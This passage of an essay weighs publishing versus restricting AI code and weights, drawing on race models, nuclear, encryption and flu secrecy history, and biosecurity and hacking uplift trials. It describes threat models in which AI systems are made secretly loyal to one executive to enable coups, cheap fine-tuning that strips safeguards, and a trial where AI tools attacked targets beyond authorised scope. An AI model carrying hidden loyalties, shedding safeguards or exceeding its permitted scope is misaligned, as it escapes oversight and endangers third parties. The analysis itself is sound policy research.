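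In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposes a similar compromise. She would share papers and data but withhold some of the code needed to run an AGI, because anyone with enough computing power could run the complete program. She is less worried than Dobrev about publishing papers, because researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper alone. She would also publish the objective function, the part of the program that specifies what the AI tries to achieve, so that the public could judge its goals. Publishing it would reveal less today, because a language model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on thousands of human or automated judgements.

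### A small model of the race

Bostrom's concern about races draws partly on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

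In an example with two teams, µ and e both equal 1, so each team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with full precautions and a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. It therefore lowers its safety, and so does its rival. As they continue, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop at a safety level of s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

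In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on a safety level of µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
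| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Publishing the code could raise the risk by adding teams and by making ability matter less, which means a lower µ. If µ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, which is one reason Bostrom's verdict on sharing it is mixed.

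But sharing might also make the teams less hostile, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies or discoveries for that purpose. When teams are uninformed, the risk depends on their enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If publication raised the number of teams from two to five, enmity would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk at 50%, which is a large drop to expect from sharing. But publication adds few teams if hardly anyone can afford to compete.

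Adding teams can make disaster less likely, even in this model. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model leaves out the benefits that Hibbard and Goertzel hoped for. It assumes that nobody outside the winning team can find a flaw and that the first AI determines the outcome. The model gives a good reason to expect hasty work when many hostile teams are close together, but its percentages aren't forecasts, and it doesn't show whether outside checking would make up for the haste.

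### How a small group could seize power

The strongest objection to limiting the code to a few custodians is that it would concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy.

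Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could replace those people and obeyed one leader, the leader would no longer need anyone's consent. Militaries would be cautious about making that replacement, but might hurry during a war or an arms race. The leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because a small force can seize power if other forces don't intervene. According to Davidson and colleagues, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

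A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to its successor, until armies and ministries were using systems that served him. This would be hard today because many employees work on each model, but it would become much easier if AI replaced most of them.

The third danger is that a few people have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a takeover by political means, hack into military systems, or secretly design and build weapons. Davidson and colleagues think such people are more likely to seek a moderate amount of power at first, and want more as opportunities arise, than to start out as would-be dictators. This is a problem for the argument for custodians, because vetting can at best establish what people want before they have that access.

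The danger depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and some of their scenarios also depend on armies that rely on robots. A custodian of today's models could not take over a country this way. But they want the protections in place before such AI exists, because a leader who already has it could block the protections.

Publishing the code would give the public some of a leading company's abilities, but not equal power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 such a company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI that was as efficient as a human brain. Members of the public with the same weights would have far fewer chips. Even a delay of a few months in publishing might also be too long. Davidson puts the chance at 40% that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in four months. If that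 happened, a company could publish each model when it was four months old and still be far ahead.

Spreading the most dangerous abilities also creates risks. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when rival companies and open models have hacking ability like Claude Mythos's, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment. A small faction might then stage a coup without overwhelming force.

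### Checks that don't require publication

Davidson and colleagues would therefore share different abilities with different people. Wherever possible, they would give the public AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work, so that no politician has a far better adviser than the rest. They would give hacking ability first to people who protect critical systems, and AI that does AI research to employees and outside auditors, who could look for secret loyalties. They would not share weapons design ability widely, and would have several government bodies supervise it. Most of the people given access would be approved to use the AI but would not be custodians of its code.

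Davidson and colleagues propose that a company divide the training of a model among separate teams and have several people review the code. The company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that later changes would be detectable. Its security measures would constrain even the most senior executives, who could otherwise demand a version without safeguards. It would also log how staff use the most capable models and protect whistleblowers.

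Governments should buy military AI from several developers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators from all the major parties should be told what the leading models can do. Davidson and colleagues also advise against merging all advanced AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. They accept that a merger could reduce racing and improve security, the benefits that supporters of custodians want. But nobody else in the country would then have comparable AI for inspecting the project's work.

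Auditors need deep access for auditing to work. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. The teams with access to its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This supports Hibbard's belief in outside checking, though by auditors rather than the general public.

A determined leader could dismantle many of these checks. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They are probably right about the opportunists, but a president who already controlled the courts and the army would not care much about contract terms. Even so, the checks would make custodians considerably less dangerous than under Dobrev's scheme.

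### Whether restriction moves the danger elsewhere

Supporters of openness also say that restriction doesn't make people safer. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if developers or governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, users will go where nobody can watch them. They may use unapproved tools, turn to foreign providers under weaker rules, or get chips illegally. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that restrictions can reduce some extreme risks, but says these shifts may cancel the gain.

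He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. In both cases, people evaded a ban on something that already existed and that somebody was willing to supply. People can't switch to an unpublished model, though they might steal it. His better example is R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips.

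R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) makes a similar point about Claude Mythos, asking whether restricting one provider's model controls an ability or only affects who can use it easily. The answer depends on whether anyone has published an equivalent model. Once someone has, the restriction mainly inconveniences law-abiding users, because people who mean harm have the most reason to look for a substitute. To show that restriction makes things worse overall, Gomes would have to compare the harm it prevents before an equivalent is published with the harm it displaces, and he doesn't estimate either.

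He also argues that withholding weights does not address the real weakness, fine-tuning. Researchers removed the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, using ten training examples and the company's own fine-tuning service. So hosted models have this weakness too, but a host can stop offering fine-tuning, while a publisher cannot stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded.

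Gomes makes a stronger case about fairness between countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, according to research he cites, and nine of those offer none of the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, people must send their data abroad or run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server. Restricting all open-weight models would leave them dependent on foreign companies. This is a good reason to keep publishing small models, but Toh and Jain's tiers would allow that anyway. It is a weaker reason to publish the largest models, because those countries don't have the chips to run them.

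Gomes would build controls into new AI chips instead of restricting weights. The chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, and a chip that failed to report would lose some of its abilities. He admits that governments could abuse these controls to shut down rivals or critics, so he would require several parties to approve any shutdown. He would also give civil society groups access to the records and make the rules expire unless governments renewed them.

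Older chips would escape the controls for years, as would many small models, which Gomes points out already run on consumer hardware. For the most capable models, he would also tie each copy to approved hardware so that nobody could duplicate it without permission. A model that people can't copy freely is no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense. His alternative therefore also restricts access to the most capable models, and somebody would have to decide who gets an approved copy.

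## What earlier attempts to restrict dangerous knowledge achieved

Dobrev compares AI with nuclear technology, and even Hibbard accepts that nuclear secrecy has arguably helped. Governments and scientists have also tried to restrict knowledge about encryption and about a dangerous flu virus, so we have some evidence of how long such secrets last and what drawbacks they have. Ord (2022) studied the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, and treats its history as informative but not as an exact guide. Encryption may be a closer comparison to AI, since it is also software.

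### Szilard's campaign against publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear energy in 1933. According to Weart, a historian of physics, Szilard was the only person concentrating on the problem for over five years. Szilard realised that if one neutron could make an atom emit two more, a chain reaction might release enormous power. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

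After German chemists split the uranium atom, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if they found that uranium emitted neutrons. In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris found that it emitted about two for each one absorbed. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, Enrico Fermi wanted to publish the New York results, while Szilard and Edward Teller did not. Fermi agreed to follow the majority, but they learned that Joliot's team had already published.

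Joliot's refusal to join the agreement to withhold papers was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one laboratory decided for everybody. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, suggests that Joliot refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review*, which its writer had sent in before all the Americans joined the agreement. Joliot may have felt cheated. Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, though a few held papers back.

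Restriction began to work in 1940, after the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee and journal editors started sending it papers on uranium. The reviewers were physicists. Authors whose papers they held back could publish after the war with the original submission dates. This gave them much the same credit as Dobrev's date stamps would.

The best candidate for a successful restriction is the withholding of a measurement on graphite. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which meant it could serve as a cheap reactor material. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a worse result from impure graphite, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. But another German physicist suspected that impurities had affected the result, and army officials thought purifying graphite would cost too much, so publishing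 Fermi's figure might not have changed their minds. The German project was also far behind for other reasons.

The halt in publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

Szilard himself was willing to use publication as a threat. By February 1940, nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction for about eight months. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper explaining how to start a chain reaction, and Albert Einstein told the government that it would be published if officials weren't interested. They asked Szilard to delay publication, and the first $6,000 for the research soon reached Columbia University.

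### Who got clearance for the bomb, and who spied

In August 1940, American army investigators advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work. They described Fermi as a Fascist and Szilard as pro-German, although Fermi had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard had fled the Nazis. The government employed both men anyway.

British officials cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a committed communist. He joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and in 1945 gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also gave them information. None of the three knew about the others, so Soviet officials could check one report against another.

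The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Managers told most of them only what their jobs required. This kept factory workers from learning how the atomic bomb was designed, but its designers had to know.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. Historians usually estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists only a year or two, because a shortage of uranium was also holding them back.

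### Information that is secret from birth

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or generating power with that material, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission removed. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because a physicist who worked out a weapon design at home would be holding restricted data even if he had never seen a government document. To get access, people had to pass an investigation of their character, associations and loyalty.

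The Act ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain then spent years developing its own, which it tested in 1952. The Act also kept American companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954. These restrictions hurt allies and businesses, but Soviet spies had already collected information about the bomb before the Act passed.

Physicists could eventually have designed a nuclear bomb without help from spies. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Treaties and alliances are part of the reason, but the main practical obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants that inspectors can look for.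 Secrecy about the machinery in those plants has probably done more good than secrecy about bomb design, though it also failed in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan took Dutch centrifuge plans to Pakistan.

In 1979 the government used the restricted data rule to sue a magazine in *United States v. Progressive*. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article because he thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the freedom of the press. His reasoning resembles the argument for delaying the release of weights, since a later court could lift the ban but nobody could recall the article once it was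 printed.

The ban lasted about six months. While it was in force, a researcher found that Los Alamos had mistakenly left reports on hydrogen bomb design on open library shelves. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed a letter from another amateur containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. By suing, the government had confirmed that Morland was roughly right. No state is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. No higher court has decided whether the government may suppress information that a private person works out independently.

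### Asking cryptographers to submit their papers

In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers invented public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. They told almost nobody, but American academics reinvented it and published it in 1976 and 1977, so the secrecy gave Britain a lead of only a few years.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, worried about papers on cryptography. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send them to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. One member of the group, George Davida, dissented. The government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and lifted it after protests.

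Some authors cooperated, but foreign researchers had little reason to, and a single uncooperative reader could make a paper public. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

A smaller group kept a more valuable secret for much longer. In about 1974, IBM researchers working on the Data Encryption Standard, which became the main American cipher, discovered a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, told nobody why. Two Israeli researchers rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. For about 16 years, users of the American standard had protection that outsiders didn't understand. But other designers couldn't defend against an attack they didn't know about, and FEAL,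 a Japanese cipher from 1987, proved very weak against it.

### Export controls and Bernstein

The United States also classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. Officials granted licences for some approved uses, such as banking. Export controls suit machines better than mathematics, and by the 1990s the methods were already in libraries around the world. (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 2026, describes those controls as a failure. A June 2026 order nevertheless applied export controls to AI models.)

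Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years over possible violations of US export controls, but never charged him. Supporters printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

To comply with US export limits on encryption, many American companies sold foreigners a weaker product with short keys. In 1997 a student broke a message encrypted with a key of the permitted length in three and a half hours. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites were still vulnerable because their owners had never removed the export-grade encryption, and attackers could make the sites fall back on it.

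Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel reasoned that cryptographers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but it stressed that it was not protecting all software. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but before it did, the government relaxed the rules to let people post open-source encryption code after notifying officials. The ruling therefore never became a binding precedent, though another appeals court reached a similar view of source code in 2000.

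### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, and that only qualified researchers get the details.

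This was close to what Dobrev proposes, but no system existed to decide who was qualified or send them the details, and export and freedom-of-information laws made it harder to build one. Some public health experts wanted the full results so that they could recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing them in full eventually. In March, the board saw revised papers, changed its mind and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

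The dispute delayed publication by about half a year, and flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year. No known outbreak has resulted from the papers, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could repeat the work and the feared event was always unlikely. The board's worst problem was that it judged the papers only after they were finished and reviewers, editors and colleagues had read them. American officials then began to review risky biological research when they fund it. AI developers could likewise set the conditions of a release before they train the model.

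### When disclosure helps defenders

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a cipher system takes far longer, and the enemy will eventually capture one. A designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can also publish the cipher and let outsiders look for weaknesses before anyone depends on it.

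Kerckhoffs was writing about systems that protect secrets, so his principle gives no reason to publish something that is dangerous in itself, though people often cite it as an argument for openness in general. An AI developer who followed it would assume that attackers know how its filters and access checks work, but could still keep the weights private. The weights would then be a little like the key, except that changing them does not disable a stolen copy.

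Publishing a flaw in a system that people already use is harder to judge, because attackers and defenders both read the paper. Suppose defenders need F years to repair the system after full publication, or S years if they only get a warning, and attackers would find the flaw on their own after R years. Publication exposes users for F years, while secrecy exposes them for S − R years, or not at all if the repair comes first. Publication is therefore better when F is less than S − R.

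If F is one year, S is four and R is two, publication leaves users exposed for one year and secrecy for two. If R, the time attackers would need, is five years instead, secrecy leaves no exposure. These numbers are invented, and R is the hardest to estimate in practice. The formula also leaves out messages that spies have already recorded. No later repair can protect those, which is a reason to withhold the details of an attack on encryption for longer than the repair takes.

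A third option is to tell only the people who can fix the flaw. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days' private notice before they publish a flaw. This works well when one company can fix the problem for everybody, but a weakness in widely used cryptography may require changes by millions of organisations.

### Two decisions in 2026

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that a team including Leiden researchers designed it to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

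Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The model exploited a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had used before. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were one of its attractions.

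Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, showed advance copies to government and industry, and published the full method with working code on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code was expected to break the smallest version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers had withdrawn HAWK on 29 July. Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk.

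Publication also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can run such an attack and see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Green adds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is replacing its encryption standards anyway.

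In December Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder choice about disclosure. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), they said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which they would adopt in their own systems by mid-2027. The NSA and two other agencies had made a similar assessment on 2 December.

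The warning seems to have prompted defenders to act, without giving attackers a method. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reported within two days that NIST was considering a faster retirement of older cryptography and that Google's Chrome browser would stop trusting some older certificates. Replacement cryptography already existed, so publishing the attack would probably have sped up the repair only a little. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

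Because the details were withheld, people spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Bitcoin lost much of its value. Yet Geller reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Withholding the details also kept outsiders from checking the findings, although Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed them after an American briefing, according to The Record. That confirmation is a useful precedent for letting a second government examine a claim without publishing it.

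The government may now want more control. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering both security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a right to see important findings first. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes accounts that it asked for a pause. The proposals would combine the clearances of 1946 with the review of 1981, and might make the review compulsory.

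Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because mathematical discoveries won't stay inside a few laboratories or one country. Goldwasser co-founded an encryption company, so she has a stake in the question, but the evidence supports her. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and a non-specialist researcher supervised the attack on HAWK, so a secret of this kind is unlikely to last 16 years again.

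### What carries over to AI code

The table compares these cases with the two parts of the core code that developers guard most closely.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | H5N1 methods | Model weights | Unpublished training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials needed | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None beyond a computer | Virus samples and a specialised laboratory | Many chips for the largest models, few for small ones | Very many chips, and data |
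| Ease of copying | Easy for plans, hard for bombs | Very easy | Easy for a paper, hard for the experiment | Very easy after a leak | Easy if short, harder if they fill a large program |
| Independent rediscovery | Years, by states | Usually a few years | Possible for similar laboratories | Rivals train equivalents, often within months | Likely, since rivals look for the same savings |
| Commercial value | Limited | Large | Small | Very large | Very large |

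Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because they are expensive, few companies make the best ones, and governments can count them. But a state needs more uranium for every bomb, whereas a developer needs its largest cluster only once to train a model whose weights others can copy without limit. Controlling chips can therefore slow the training of new models much better than it can contain a published one. Published weights can keep spreading despite restrictions, as the encryption software PGP did.

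Rediscovery is also faster than in most of the older cases. Restricting a model may give defenders a few months, which helps if they have a specific way to use them, as they did in December. Cryptographers already had a replacement for the weak algorithms, but nobody has one for the human immune system, so a few months' warning about a model that helps make biological weapons might achieve much less. However, withholding such a model avoids the main drawback of secrecy in cryptography, which is that it leaves a hidden flaw in something the public relies on.

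*Bernstein* applies better to training code than to weights. Programmers write training code and read each other's, just as Bernstein's colleagues could read Snuffle. Hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading weights, so a court could accept everything the panel said in 1999 and still allow the government to restrict weights.

Commercial pressure may also work differently with AI. American software companies lobbied against the encryption controls because they were losing foreign sales, which helped end the controls. The companies with the most capable AI models earn money by keeping the weights private, so they have much less reason to fight a ban on publishing them. Developers of open-weight models, and the businesses that build on them, would have to do most of the lobbying.

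## What experiments show about people who obtain the code

Dobrev feared that publishing an AI would give great power to people who could never have built one. Researchers can test part of this by giving some beginners an AI model, giving others only the internet, and comparing how well they do at a difficult task. The difference, which they call "uplift", is a rough measure of the marginal risk of AI, because the internet group shows what people can already do without AI.

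Early trials found that access to a language model helped participants little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one from 2024, 15 teams worked on a biological threat, and those with a language model did not do significantly better than those without. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts and its Claude 3 model also found no significant benefit. In a 2025 trial, however, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4. That trial helped persuade Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials like it were very small, some with eight to ten participants.

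### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to work without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

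The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came closer than most to testing a model with its safeguards removed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

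Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with individual steps. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. That difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

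So few people finished that the main result is only weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a huge effect unlikely, but there could still be an effect large enough to matter to a biosecurity official.

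The participants' difficulties help explain the result. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners had no way to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

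A real attacker would be worse off than the trial's participants in some ways and might be better off in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to get without attracting attention. But an attacker might also have more than the trial's eight weeks, practise using the models, or recruit someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

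### Similar models, without the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 beginners on computer-based biology problems and found that AI had a large effect. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without AI. The models were from the same generation as those in the Boston trial.

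Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the beginners had become experts.

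On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than beginners did using them. In a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while beginners using them scored 25%. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor judgement about when to rely on the models may partly explain the gap. Such a trial can therefore understate how much a model could help someone who knows how to use it.

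One task bears on Dobrev's wish to restrict articles as well as programs. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that described the key method, and AI no longer gave an advantage. People scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Perhaps much of AI's help in other tasks came from finding the right published information. But this is only weak evidence, because the task had flaws, including an accidental omission from the participants' instructions.

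Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Most of these models were hosted, so the finding weakens the case for hosting as it worked in mid-2025. A developer who keeps the weights private but lets the model answer dangerous questions gives up the benefits of publication for little extra safety, though they can still improve the safeguards later.

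The results of the two trials are consistent if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. The laboratory beginners had to recognise unhealthy cells and keep their equipment sterile, and the computer tasks required neither. Both trials are also out of date, because all the models they used are more than a year old. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so anyone can probably now download a model at least as capable as those tested.

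### People who test computer security

One might expect AI to help more with hacking, which needs no laboratory. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They grouped 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and the other could use no AI. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

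The people with AI found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines, and more of them got into the internal parts of the network, though the best individual score came from someone without AI. The model helped people who could steer it, but when Yu and colleagues ran it by itself for the same length of time, it failed to get into any internal machine.

The participants with AI also probed systems they had no permission to test much more often. They were paid volunteers who had chosen to study security, and none of them was trying to do harm. They had written limits, but the software they worked with kept suggesting or attacking new targets. On a real network, they might have disrupted a hospital or a supplier that had never agreed to a test. This is the closest thing in these studies to what Dobrev called Chernobyl.

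Yu and colleagues picked this model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work with safety refusals, which would also make it attractive to criminals. But their pairs were not selected for being beginners, so the study provides little evidence about whether a complete novice could become a hacker. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice through hacking exercises and reports signs of faster progress with AI. Without a randomised comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the learner's own talent.

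### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it further. This can also happen by accident, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the damage when it does. Developers who want to publish weights have therefore looked for protections that survive further training.

The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anybody to unlock. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, the main experiment on this. They trained several models from scratch, each with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. An automatic filter removed documents about biological threats from the training data for some models but not the others. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

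The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text.

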